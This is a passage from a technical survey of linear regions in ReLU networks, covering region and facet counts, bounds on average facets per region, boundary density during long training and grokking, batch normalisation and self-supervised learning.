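| 32 | 7 | 32 | no success with up to 192 |

Comparing the trained networks with the necessary minimum number of neurons exaggerates the gap. A network with three layers and five neurons has about 15 adjustable numbers, while a 16-piece function has 32 (15 kink positions and 17 heights), so no such network can match every target. The trained networks still needed 9 to 27 times as many neurons as are enough in one layer.

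Suitable weights also existed for the two targets that no network learned. In a network with three layers of 64 neurons, the first layer can create all the kinks and the other two can pass the result on. The networks probably failed because training had difficulty moving the kinks to the right places, rather than because they had too few pieces. A wide random network with 192 neurons has about 193 pieces on average, although not all of them fall between 0 and 1.

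The exact thresholds depend on the error limit and the training budget. A limit on the largest error is strict, because one misplaced kink can make a run fail. A longer or better-tuned run might succeed with fewer neurons, and the paper attributes part of the gap to limited optimisation. The result that 8 pieces needed more neurons than 12 or 16 probably means little, because each setting had only three runs. Still, training failed on targets that a single layer of 24 or 32 neurons can represent without folding. Finding the coordinated weights of a folding network should be even harder.

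### Forcing the count

Milkert and colleagues tried to get around the problem by training only among weights that already give an exponential count. Their basic network has one input and four neurons per layer. Each layer applies a triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to a and falls back to 0 at 1. The peak position a can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two neurons make the triangle:

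x/a − ReLU(x − a)/(a − a²)

The first neuron is on for all inputs above 0 and produces the rising line. The second turns on at a and bends the line downwards. With a = ½, this is one fold of Telgarsky's sawtooth. Any other value of a makes the tooth lopsided, but each layer still doubles the number of pieces, so k layers always make 2^k.

The sawtooth itself is rarely a useful output, so a third neuron in each layer keeps a running sum of the waves from all the layers so far, with decreasing coefficients, and a fourth supplies a shrinking bias. If every peak is at ½, the network approximates x² by subtracting from x the first wave divided by 4, the second divided by 16, the third divided by 64 and so on. Each additional layer divides the largest error by four. Other peak positions give other convex functions, or concave ones if the network adds the waves instead of subtracting them.

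In the first of two training phases, gradient descent adjusts only the peak positions, and a formula converts these into weights. Every choice of peaks gives 2^k pieces, so no step can reduce the number. The formula also sets the coefficients of the waves so that the output would become a smooth curve if the network had infinitely many layers. In the second phase, gradient descent adjusts the weights directly, and the network is no longer guaranteed to have 2^k pieces.

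Milkert and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on four functions that curve in only one direction between 0 and 1. Every network had five hidden layers of four neurons and trained for 1,000 epochs on 500 evenly spaced points. About half of the networks with ordinary random weights collapsed because a whole layer switched off, so the table gives the lowest mean squared error among 30 networks of each type:

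| Target | Random start | 2⁵ pieces at the start, then ordinary training | Peak positions first, then ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| x¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| sine (quarter period) | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| tanh(3x) | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The full method reduced the error by a factor of 25 to about 890. For three of the functions, much of the gain came from the starting weights alone, but for x¹¹ the starting weights hardly helped, and the network needed the restricted phase as well.

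The advantage also held between the training points. With ten training points, the best error on ten points in between was 3 to 43 times lower than with ordinary training, even though the network had more pieces than training points.

The lowest possible mean squared error for x³ with m ideally placed pieces is roughly 0.009/m⁴, so large differences in error correspond to much smaller differences in the number of useful pieces. The best ordinary network did about as well as 5 ideally placed pieces, and the best restricted network did about as well as 19. Both are far below 3,125, the maximum for a network with one input and five layers of four neurons.

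The restricted network doesn't have many more pieces than an average random network. Its five layers make 32 pieces from 20 neurons, while a wide random network with 20 neurons would have about 21 on the whole line. But all of the restricted network's pieces lie between 0 and 1, where the data are, and its starting function already curves in the right direction. Milkert and colleagues estimate that this starting curve only accounts for errors down to about 10⁻⁴, so it doesn't explain the final accuracy.

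The experiments show that gradient descent can make good use of many pieces when a network starts with them. They also suggest that fragility isn't the complete explanation, at least at this depth, because ordinary training improved these networks without first destroying what made them accurate. But the method only works directly for a narrow family of functions, because one peak position per layer determines all the pieces and the network can't shape them independently.

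To handle other functions and more inputs, Milkert and colleagues use the four-neuron-wide network as a building block. Each block replaces the activation function of one neuron in a larger network and receives a weighted sum of the inputs. The difference of two blocks can represent a function that curves upward in some places and downward in others. For x³ − x, two blocks had an error of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 8 × 10⁻⁶ for an ordinary network with five layers of eight neurons. For the cube of the distance from the origin in the plane, the error was 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ with blocks and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ without them.

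With more inputs, the kinks of a block become parallel hyperplanes, which limits how the blocks can divide the space. With 2 inputs, 32 blocks of five layers give about 478,000 regions, only 2.3 times the count for a shallow network with the same 640 neurons. The number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of each block, so much higher counts would require deeper blocks.

On practical tasks the benefit mostly disappeared. Milkert and colleagues used 32 blocks to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements. When the second phase could adjust all the weights, including the connections between blocks, the test error was 22.3, compared with 21.2 for an ordinary network of the same size. The blocks did better only when both networks had to keep their groups of four neurons separate, with an error of 30.1 compared with 40.8 for the ordinary network.

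They also put the blocks into the final layers of the image classifier VGG-16 and retrained these layers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The modified network was ahead early in training, but both versions ended with similar accuracy. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Milkert and colleagues suggest that image classification may not require very precise borders between classes, and that a large regression task would better test whether the extra pieces are useful.

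## The shape of the regions (2023 to 2026)

A network with few regions can still compute a complicated function if the regions have complicated shapes. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to research that only counts regions, and proposed counting the facets of each region too.

Each neuron contributes at most one facet to a region, so a region can have at most as many facets as the network has neurons. A network with 96 neurons reaches this limit if their lines are all tangent to the same circle, which makes the region in the middle a polygon with 96 sides. A bounded region in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 facets, so the simplest bounded region in the plane is a triangle.

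Fan and colleagues call a region simple if it has fewer facets than half the number of neurons. This threshold is a convention, which they describe as unofficial. It rises with the number of neurons, so in a network with 2 inputs and 1,000 neurons, a polygon with 400 sides would count as simple.

### Facet counts in random and trained networks

Fan and colleagues started with random networks that had 3 inputs and two hidden layers, with either 40 and 20 neurons or 80 and 40. They drew 8,000 random points from a cube and examined every region that contained at least one. With all four initialisation schemes they tried, the regions had far fewer facets than the maximum, which is 120 for the larger network. The larger network's regions had no more facets than the smaller one's. Adding layers produced more regions but not more complicated ones. In one set of networks with four hidden layers of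 40 neurons, most regions had between 4 and 10 facets.

They then trained a network with 5 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons on 388,878 medical records to predict which COVID-19 patients were at high risk. During training, the number of regions fell, regions with 10 to 13 facets became more common, and regions with fewer than 8 became rarer. After training, the most complicated region had at most 22 of a possible 40 facets, close to their threshold of 20 but maybe slightly above it.

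Fan and colleagues suggest that the network may mainly use the regions with 10 to 13 facets to fit the data. But all five inputs are yes-or-no answers, such as whether the patient smokes or has high blood pressure. The records therefore contain at most 32 different inputs, which lie in at most 32 regions.

The largest network was a modified LeNet-5, a small convolutional image classifier, trained on MNIST. Each of its regions is defined by 26,796 inequalities in a 784-dimensional space. Finding all the facets exactly would take too long, so Fan and colleagues used hit-and-run sampling. The program starts inside a region, moves in a random direction until it reaches the boundary, and records which inequality defines the boundary there. It repeats this until 1,000 attempts in a row yield no new facet.

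In the regions around 200 images of random noise, the program found an average of 1,677 facets per region, about 6% of the possible number. This is a lower bound, because random directions rarely hit small facets. The stopping rule makes it likely that the missed facets would together receive less than 1% of the hits, but there could still be many of them. Regions that contain digits may also differ from these regions around noise.

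### Why polygons average fewer than four sides

For networks with two inputs, a short argument gives an upper bound on the average number of sides per region. Fan and colleagues use it for a square input space, and it also works for the whole plane.

The plane starts as one region with no sides. Each neuron's boundary is straight within an existing region, so it splits that region with a single cut. The cut becomes a side of both parts, which adds two sides. Each end of the cut that lies on an existing side splits that side in two, which adds one more. A cut has at most two ends, so it adds one region and at most four sides.

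Producing a network's R regions takes R − 1 cuts, so the regions have at most 4(R − 1) sides in total and fewer than four on average. This holds for any number of layers, any width and any weights.

In the four-neuron example with 13 regions, the three lines cross each other and form 9 edges. The ring splits six of these edges in two and adds six of its own, for a total of 21. Each edge is a side of two regions, so the regions have 42 sides in total, an average of about 3.2 each. This is six fewer than the limit of 48 sides for 12 cuts, because each of the three lines has two ends that extend to infinity instead of meeting another side.

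A single region can still have many sides, but the other regions must then have few. The 96 lines around a circle make one region with 96 sides, but if no two are parallel, the average over all 4,657 regions is 3.96 sides.

This result also undermines one of Fan and colleagues' arguments. They concluded that the full regions must be simple because almost all the polygons in two-dimensional slices through the input space of a network trained on MNIST were triangles or quadrilaterals. But a network restricted to a plane is a network with two inputs, so the polygons in any slice have fewer than four sides on average. The slices would look much the same even if the full regions had thousands of facets.

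### Networks with more inputs

For one hidden layer and generic weights, the corresponding limit in d dimensions is an average of 2d facets per region. Gaines and Bi credit this result to a 1991 paper by Fukuda and colleagues on hyperplane arrangements. Fan and colleagues prove almost the same limit for one-layer networks. They also consider low-rank first-layer weights, where the neurons respond to only d₀ independent directions in the input space. The limit is then about 2d₀, because the regions extend unchanged in all other directions.

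Gaines and Bi state a much more general theorem, that the average number of facets per region is at most 2d in every fully connected ReLU network with generic weights, whatever its depth and width. Their proof extends the argument about cuts. In d dimensions, a cut through a region is a flat piece with d − 1 dimensions. It becomes a facet of both halves and divides every facet it crosses in two. A cut with k facets of its own therefore adds one region and 2 + k facets.

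In three dimensions, the piece is a polygon that can have any number of sides, so a single cut may add many facets. The proof therefore averages over all the pieces of a neuron's boundary. The other neurons divide this boundary into pieces, just as they divide the input space into regions, but the boundary has one dimension fewer. If the limit also holds in d − 1 dimensions, the average piece has at most 2(d − 1) facets, and the average cut adds at most 2 + 2(d − 1) = 2d facets. Repeating this for every neuron gives the theorem.

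The averages that Gaines and Bi measured in trained networks all fit this limit. The table shows their results for layers of 16 neurons:

| Hidden layers | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.74 | 5.55 | 7.32 | 9.02 |
| 2 | 3.87 | 5.80 | 7.72 | 9.61 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 5.88 | 7.82 | 9.78 |
| 4 | 3.94 | 5.91 | 7.85 | 9.80 |
| Limit (2d) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The most common number of facets was slightly below 2d, and a small share of regions had many more. Gaines and Bi also show that every region has at least d facets if the first layer has at least d neurons.

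### An exception to the theorem

The step from regions to boundaries doesn't work for every deep network with three or more inputs. With three inputs, a neuron's boundary is a surface. If it is flat, its pieces have fewer than four sides on average, as in the plane. But a bent boundary can close up into a surface with holes, like a pretzel. When four pieces meet at every corner, Euler's formula gives the average number of sides on a connected closed surface as

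4 + 8(h − 1)/F

where F is the number of pieces and h is the number of holes. This is below four for a sphere and exactly four for a ring-shaped surface, but above four for any surface with two or more holes.

A small network can produce such a surface. Give it three inputs and nine first-layer neurons, three for each input, and combine the three neurons for an input t into

u(t) = 9 − 3 ReLU(t + 2) + 2 ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(2 − t)

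The function u(t) rises to 1 at t = −2, falls to −1 at t = 0, rises to 1 again at t = 2 and then keeps falling. Each second-layer neuron has the pre-activation u(x) + u(y) + u(z) − c, with a different c between −1 and 1. The sum u(x) + u(y) + u(z) is largest at the eight corners of a cube, stays above c along the cube's edges and drops below c at the centre of each face. Each neuron is therefore active inside a thickened wire frame of the cube, and its boundary is the surface of that frame, which has five holes.

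The nine first-layer planes divide the space into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 boxes, and each frame surface passes through all of them. The 64 pieces of each surface have an average of 4 + 8 × 4/64 = 4.5 sides. Each second-layer neuron therefore adds 64 regions and an average of 6.5 facets per added region, more than 2d = 6.

Some of the first-layer planes are parallel, so these exact weights aren't generic. Tilting the planes slightly fixes this and adds regions far away, for a total of 130 before the second layer, but doesn't change how the frames cut the boxes. With four second-layer neurons, the tilted network has 386 regions with an average of 6.04 facets each (2,330 in total, counting a shared facet once for each region). More second-layer neurons bring the average closer to 6.5. Small changes to the weights don't change these numbers, so the exceptions don't have measure zero.

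The limit of 2d therefore always holds for two inputs at any depth, and for one hidden layer with any number of inputs and generic weights. In deeper networks with more inputs, Gaines and Bi observed the limit in practice, but some choices of weights give values above it.

### What a low average says about training

The low average isn't evidence that training favours simple regions. With two inputs or a single hidden layer, the average can't exceed 2d for generic weights. In a deeper network with more inputs, it can exceed 2d only if the boundaries have many holes. Fan and colleagues found simple regions in random networks as well as trained ones.

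*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* acknowledges that the simplicity doesn't depend on gradient descent but still calls it an implicit bias. That term usually refers to a tendency of the training method, and the paper extends it to include constraints from the network's own geometry. The paper explains the simplicity in deep networks by the fact that later layers cut regions that are already small. Two new boundaries rarely cross inside the same small region, so later layers can't easily give any one region many new facets.

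They also argue that training should make regions even simpler, since other research suggests that gradient descent tends to produce low-rank weights. Their COVID-19 experiment doesn't support this, because the typical number of facets rose slightly during training.

### Fan and colleagues' complicated regions

Fan and colleagues also describe a network whose regions have many facets on average, which seems to contradict the limit even for simple boundaries. With three inputs, the first layer has n planes that meet at one point and enclose a cone with n facets. Second-layer neurons then cut the cone repeatedly. Each one subtracts very large multiples of the outputs of first-layer neurons that are active only outside the cone, which keeps it from cutting anything else. As these weights go to infinity, each cut adds one region with about n facets inside the cone and no regions outside it, so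 the average approaches n.

With finite weights, a neuron's boundary is continuous, so the cuts continue past the edge of the cone into the neighbouring regions, where they turn sharply and cut off a thin sliver of each. Suppose the cone has 100 facets. A cut inside it runs parallel to one facet and crosses the other 99, so it has 99 sides and 98 corners. The boundary has another piece across each side and, because four pieces meet at each corner, one more opposite each corner. At least 197 other pieces surround the one in the cone, and each creates another region.

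Larger weights make the slivers thinner but don't reduce their number. Each second-layer neuron in this construction is active inside a convex set, so its boundary has no holes, and the pieces of the boundary have at most four sides on average. At any finite weights, each neuron therefore adds at most six facets per new region on average, consistent with the limit of 2d. The average of about n counts only the regions inside the cone and is correct only at infinite weights.

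### Random points favour large regions

LeNet has 784 inputs, so the limit of 2d is 1,568 facets, but hit-and-run sampling found an average of 1,677, and the true number may be higher. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover convolutional networks. A sampled average could also exceed the limit in a network the theorem does cover, because the theorem's average counts every region equally, while Fan and colleagues chose regions by picking random points, which are more likely to land in large regions.

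*Random line tessellations of the plane* (Hilhorst and Calka, 2008) gives the size of this effect for random straight lines in the plane. The polygons between the lines have exactly 4 sides on average, but the polygon that contains a fixed point has an average of π²/2, or about 4.93. The probability that a polygon contains the point is proportional to its area, and larger polygons tend to have more sides. About 36% of the polygons are triangles, but the fixed point has only an 8% chance of lying in one.

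The region around a fixed point has more facets on average than the average region, and the difference grows with the number of dimensions. *Expected f-vector of the Poisson Zero Polytope and Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko, 2019) gives exact formulas for random hyperplanes with no preferred direction or position. In three dimensions, the average region has 6 facets, while the region around a fixed point has about 8.6. In d dimensions, the average region has 2d facets, and *Face numbers of high-dimensional Poisson zero cells* (Kabluchko, 2021) proves that the region around a fixed point has about 1.45 × d^(3/2) when d is large.

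For d = 784, this formula gives about 31,800 facets, roughly 20 times as many as 2d. That is unrealistic for the LeNet network, which has only 26,796 inequalities per region, because the formula assumes infinitely many hyperplanes with independent positions. But it shows that regions chosen by random points can have far more than 2d facets without anything unusual about the network. An average of 1,677 is low by comparison, although sampling may have missed many facets.

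The same effect could influence Fan and colleagues' results for small networks. They counted each region once, however many points it contained, but 8,000 points can still miss many of the smallest regions.

### Regions that contain training data

Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data tend to have more facets than the average region. They tested three trained networks:

- a network that predicts house prices in California from 8 inputs, with one layer of 128 neurons
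- the last part of an MNIST classifier, with 5 inputs and three layers of 8 neurons
- the last part of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 10 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons

The last parts of the two classifiers took the outputs of earlier layers as input instead of pixels. For each network, Gaines and Bi located the regions containing 10,000 random training examples. In all three networks, these regions tended to have more than 2d facets. They repeated the measurement for the MNIST network after every epoch and found that the data gradually came to lie in regions with relatively many facets.

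The housing network has only one hidden layer, so for generic weights a formula fixes the average number of facets per region over its whole input space at about 15.9, just below 2d = 16. Training can't change this average, but it can change which regions contain the data.

Gaines and Bi don't know why the data lie in regions with more facets. Part of the reason could be that training examples, like random points, tend to fall in large regions. Comparing the data's regions with regions containing random points from the same part of the input space would test this, but Gaines and Bi compared them with all the other regions they had found. For the housing and CIFAR-10 networks, these were only the first 8 million regions in their search, which may not be representative.

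Gaines and Bi also found that regions with many facets were more likely to be unbounded, meaning that they extend to infinity. Regions containing data were unbounded more often than other regions in the two classifiers, but less often in the housing network. They suggest that classifiers need most of their boundaries between the classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions. A network that predicts a number has to fit the data points themselves, so it may place more boundaries around them.

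### How far apart the regions are

Gaines and Bi represent each region as a node in a graph and link two nodes when their regions share a facet. Each region has as many links as facets, so the limit of 2d on the average number of facets also applies to the average number of links. The graph's diameter is the largest number of facets that a shortest path between any two regions crosses.

In a one-layer network with generic weights, the diameter is exactly N, because a straight path crosses each neuron's boundary at most once and two regions at opposite ends of the space differ in the state of every neuron. In a deeper network, a straight path can cross the same boundary many times, but Gaines and Bi show that the diameter is less than (n + 1)^L for L layers of n neurons.

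This is also the maximum number of regions along a straight line, so in the network with 2 inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, a straight path crosses at most 35,936 facets. Unlike the number of regions, the limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

Gaines and Bi also give a lower bound. Each region has at most N neighbours, so a path with only a few crossings can reach only a limited number of regions. For 64 neurons and 5 million regions, this weak bound guarantees only that some pair of regions is at least four crossings apart.

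For trained networks with four layers of 16 neurons and 2 to 5 inputs, the estimated diameter was between 71 and 82 crossings, far below the upper limit of 83,520. As the number of inputs increased from 2 to 5, the number of regions rose from about 2,100 to 5 million. The diameter estimates are probably too high, because each is the midpoint between an upper and a lower bound. For one layer of 16 neurons, the same method gave 19 to 23 instead of the correct value of 16. The true diameters of the deeper networks are therefore probably not much larger than their number of neurons, 64, and may be smaller. In this respect too, they resemble one-layer networks with the same number of neurons.

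Gaines and Bi propose using the path length to study generalisation. An earlier study measured the distance between training and test examples by counting the neurons whose states differ, but this count can be too small for deep networks, because a path may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once. In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, Bosca, Rask and colleagues (2026) study the same graph in networks that sort inputs into two classes. They split it with the Fiedler partition, a standard method that looks for two halves with few links between them, and report that the dividing line appears to correlate with the border between the classes.

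## Regions near the data during long training (2024 to 2026)

The total number of regions may not reflect how many lie near the data, because real inputs usually occupy a small part of the input space. For example, almost all random 784-pixel images look like static rather than digits. A one-layer network with 2 inputs and 96 neurons has 4,657 regions for almost all weights, but all the data could lie inside one region, where the network computes a single linear function. With other weights, hundreds of boundary crossings could lie among the data points. Researchers therefore also measure how closely the boundaries surround individual inputs.

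### Distance to the nearest boundary

Inside a region, each neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so it would reach zero at a distance from the current input equal to the pre-activation's absolute value divided by the norm of its gradient. Hanin and Rolnick point out that the smallest of these distances over all neurons is exactly the distance to the nearest boundary.

In the four-neuron example, the point (0.3, 0.3) lies inside the triangle. The first-layer pre-activations there are −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4, and their gradients have sizes 1, 1 and √2. The distances to the three sides are therefore 0.3, 0.3 and about 0.28, so the slanted side is nearest. The second-layer neuron has a gradient of zero inside the triangle, so it does not limit the distance.

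In the MNIST experiments described earlier, this distance averaged about 0.4/N to 1.5/N, or 0.004 to 0.016 for 96 neurons. Hanin and Rolnick measured it at 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the images. In these 20-epoch runs, the results at training and test images were similar to those at the random points.

Hanin and Rolnick also connected the typical distance to a region boundary with adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify them. They considered two inputs closer together than this distance unlikely to receive different labels, because the inputs probably share a region. This is a heuristic, since the border between two classes can also run through a region.

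In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak and colleagues found that networks were strongly robust near the training data, especially with ReLUs and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples), according to the summary in Muthivhi and van Zyl's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026). Hanin and Rolnick saw a slight shift towards larger regions after training, which they considered consistent with this finding.

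### The late drop

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks for much longer to study grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

To estimate the density of boundaries around an input, they choose 25 random perpendicular directions and move a small distance r, usually 0.005, both ways along each. They pass the resulting 50 points through the network and count the neurons in each layer that are on for some points and off for others. Each of these neurons has a boundary that passes between the points.

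This count is exact in the first layer for the solid whose corners are the 50 points, but approximate in later layers because the earlier layers bend the solid. In one convolutional network, the distortion stayed low for r up to about 0.014. Humayun and colleagues compared their estimate with exact region counts from SplineCam for an MNIST network, and the two followed similar curves during training.

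The density typically fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again around both training and test points. The initial fall and rise resemble the dip and recovery that Hanin and Rolnick saw. They trained for 20 epochs, which may have been too few to reach the second fall. Humayun and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images, and the second fall began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the images.

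At about the same time, the network began to withstand adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues generated these with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient to increase the network's error while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. When they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, its robustness began to rise after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, its accuracy on attacked images was almost as high as on ordinary test images.

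On MNIST, SplineCam slices showed that the boundaries had gathered near the border between classes. They had not simply moved from the data into empty space, since the density fell around random points too. One network had started with weights eight times the usual size, a known way to provoke grokking. In that network, two windows near the border between classes contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two windows of the same area further away contained 32,018 and 33,273.

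The late drop also appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare, and a transformer that learned modular addition. The last two use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so they don't have linear regions in the strict sense. The method still works on them because it counts only sign changes in the neurons' pre-activations.

The late phase began earlier with larger networks, larger batches and more training data, and later with more randomly labelled data. The effect of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, is less clear. Humayun and colleagues found that it could hasten, delay or remove the drop, depending on its strength. In experiments by Patel and Montúfar, the drop appeared to come earlier with stronger weight decay.

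Humayun and colleagues plausibly suggest that region boundaries move near the border between classes because a classifier's output needs to bend most sharply there. They don't know why this happens so late in training.

### A definition of local complexity

Patel and Montúfar define local complexity as the density of boundaries at a point, averaged over the data. For fixed weights, a boundary either passes through a given point or it doesn't, so the density there isn't a useful number. They therefore add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which blurs each boundary. The density at x is then the expected size of the boundaries inside a small ball around x, divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball shrinks to a point.

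They prove that it equals the sum over all neurons of

E[ |∇v(x)| × φ(v(x)) × 1(the neuron can affect the output at x) ]

where v is the neuron's pre-activation before its own noise, φ is the density of the noise, and the last factor is 1 or 0. The average E runs over the data and the noise. A neuron contributes most where its pre-activation is steep and close to zero. The formula closely resembles Hanin and Rolnick's for random networks, but it describes one particular trained network and gives weight only to places where there are data.

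Patel and Montúfar illustrate the formula with a single neuron. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the network computes ReLU(2x − 1), which has a kink at x = 0.5. The density at x is 2φ(2x − 1), which is about 8 at the kink, 1.1 at x = 0.6, and practically zero at x = 0.8. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the local complexity is about 1, meaning one kink per unit of length. If they are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, it is practically zero, although the network still has two regions.

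Local complexity depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. The network 10 × ReLU(0.2x − 0.1) computes the same function as ReLU(2x − 1), but noise of the same size moves its kink ten times as far. For data between 0.8 and 1, this raises the local complexity from practically zero to 0.58. A change in local complexity during training can therefore partly reflect a change in the scale of the weights. The count by Humayun and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its pre-activation.

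### What the theorems connect

Patel and Montúfar prove bounds that connect local complexity to three other quantities.

The first is the rank of the features, the number of independent directions in which a layer's pre-activations change when the input moves slightly. Low rank and bounded gradients together limit the sum of the neurons' gradients, and therefore limit local complexity. Conversely, low local complexity limits the number of directions in which a layer responds strongly, up to error terms. The form of the first bound is sound, but its printed constant uses the number of inputs where it should use the square root of the layer's width.

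The second is total variation, here the average size of the output's gradient over the data. The output's gradient comes from passing a hidden layer's gradients through the remaining layers, which can amplify them by at most some factor. Low local complexity therefore limits total variation if this factor is moderate and the error terms are small. These terms can be large. For example, on data between 0.8 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) has a local complexity of practically zero but a slope of 2 at every data point.

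Patel and Montúfar also prove that a small enough total variation rules out adversarial examples near a point, but only for classifiers with one input variable. To change the label, the output has to fall from its value at that point to below zero, which requires a certain total amount of slope between the point and the adversarial example. With more input variables, the output could be steep along a narrow path that hardly affects the average slope.

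The third quantity is the representation cost, the smallest overall size of weights and biases that can produce the same function. Patel and Montúfar state that local complexity is at most a constant times this cost raised to the power of the depth. Their argument supports such a bound in terms of the size of the network's actual weights. It extends to the representation cost only if the network uses the smallest possible weights, because rescaling a neuron can change local complexity without changing the function.

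This bound suggests why weight decay might reduce local complexity. A more specific prediction is that late in training, local complexity grows at most logarithmically in 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. This prediction relies on a result for smooth networks that may not carry over to ReLUs. Patel and Montúfar show that for networks with one hidden layer, local complexity barely changes in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move.

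The theorems compare quantities for one set of weights. They don't prove that training lowers local complexity, so the evidence for the late drop comes from experiments:

- On a synthetic task with 100 inputs and 2 outputs, local complexity and feature rank fell together. Their correlation was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth.
- On MNIST, the rank behaved less regularly, but it dropped at about the same time as local complexity did late in training.
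- Across runs with different amounts of weight decay, the quantity in the logarithmic bound explained about 70% of the variation in final local complexity.
- With starting weights twice the usual size, total variation and local complexity both fell late in training on MNIST, and robustness rose.
- With ordinary He initialisation, robustness again rose as local complexity fell, but total variation spiked. Patel and Montúfar attribute this to the later layers, which had begun to amplify their inputs more.

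### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation centres each neuron's pre-activations on every batch, so the neuron's original bias has no effect during training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* that, within a layer's own input space, each neuron's boundary is parallel to a hyperplane through the batch's mean. Its distance from that hyperplane is the ratio of the neuron's learned shift to its learned scale, multiplied by the batch's spread perpendicular to the hyperplane.

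If this ratio is between −1 and 1, the boundary cuts every box that is centred on the mean and contains the batch, apart from a tiny correction. Without batch normalisation, unsuitable biases can leave the whole box uncut.

Boundaries that cut the box can still form few regions. The learned shifts start at zero, so all the boundaries initially pass through the mean. With 2 inputs and one layer of 32 neurons, this gives only 64 regions. Once training has moved the lines slightly apart, most pairs cross at separate points inside the box, and the number of regions can approach the maximum of 529.

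Qi and colleagues trained one-layer networks of 32 to 128 neurons on three small two-dimensional datasets for 100 epochs. In a square around the data, networks with batch normalisation reached 71% to 85% of the maximum, compared with 24% to 55% for the others. Deeper networks showed a larger difference:

| Network (2 inputs) | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation | Shallow count |
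|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 | 73,921 |
| 3 layers of 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 | 18,529 |
| 5 layers of 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 | 12,881 |

With batch normalisation, the square alone contains 1.6 to 3 times the shallow count for the whole plane. This is still far from exponential growth. Folding guarantees that some weights give the network with five layers of 32 about 3.7 × 10¹² regions. Ten seeds gave an average of 161,100 regions with a standard deviation of 22. This variation is surprisingly small, so the runs may have had more in common than different seeds would suggest.

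The positions of the boundaries follow from a proof, but the claim that batch normalisation gives more regions after training rests on two hypotheses that Qi and colleagues tested but did not prove. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they could count regions exactly only in two-dimensional slices, which contained more regions with batch normalisation. They also counted the boundaries that cut boxes around the data's mean, and found more with batch normalisation for every box above a very small size.

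These squares and boxes surround the dataset's centre, not individual examples, and the two-dimensional experiments lasted only about 400 training steps, so they provide little evidence about the late drop. Humayun and colleagues tested longer training with batch normalisation. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the density around the data rose from the start and later fell somewhat, but it stayed higher than without batch normalisation, and the late gain in robustness didn't appear. In a ResNet-18 on the full ImageNet dataset, the density kept rising throughout training. So the "always" in their title doesn't extend to networks with batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use.

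### Reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured the density of regions along trajectories, the sequences of states that the network's actions produce. Patel and Montúfar summarise the result as a decrease in density during training. Such a decrease is harder to interpret than one around fixed images, because the trajectories change as the network learns and the density along them can fall even if no region boundary moves.

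Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, often by making it give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. Contrastive methods also push the outputs for different images apart, while self-distillation methods don't. Muthivhi and van Zyl trained the same encoder with seven methods for 100 epochs and used SplineCam to count regions in a plane through three images from different classes:

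| Method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (labels) | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss (labels) | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon (labels) | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo (contrastive) | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam (self-distillation) | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
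| BYOL (self-distillation) | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

They conclude that self-supervised methods reach comparable accuracy with far fewer regions. The best support is a comparison at nearly equal accuracy. On MNIST, SupCon had about 7,200 regions when it reached 83.7%, while SimCLR had 4,297 at 83.5%. But the final accuracies in the table are all lower without labels, and MoCo had more regions on MNIST than the triplet loss did.

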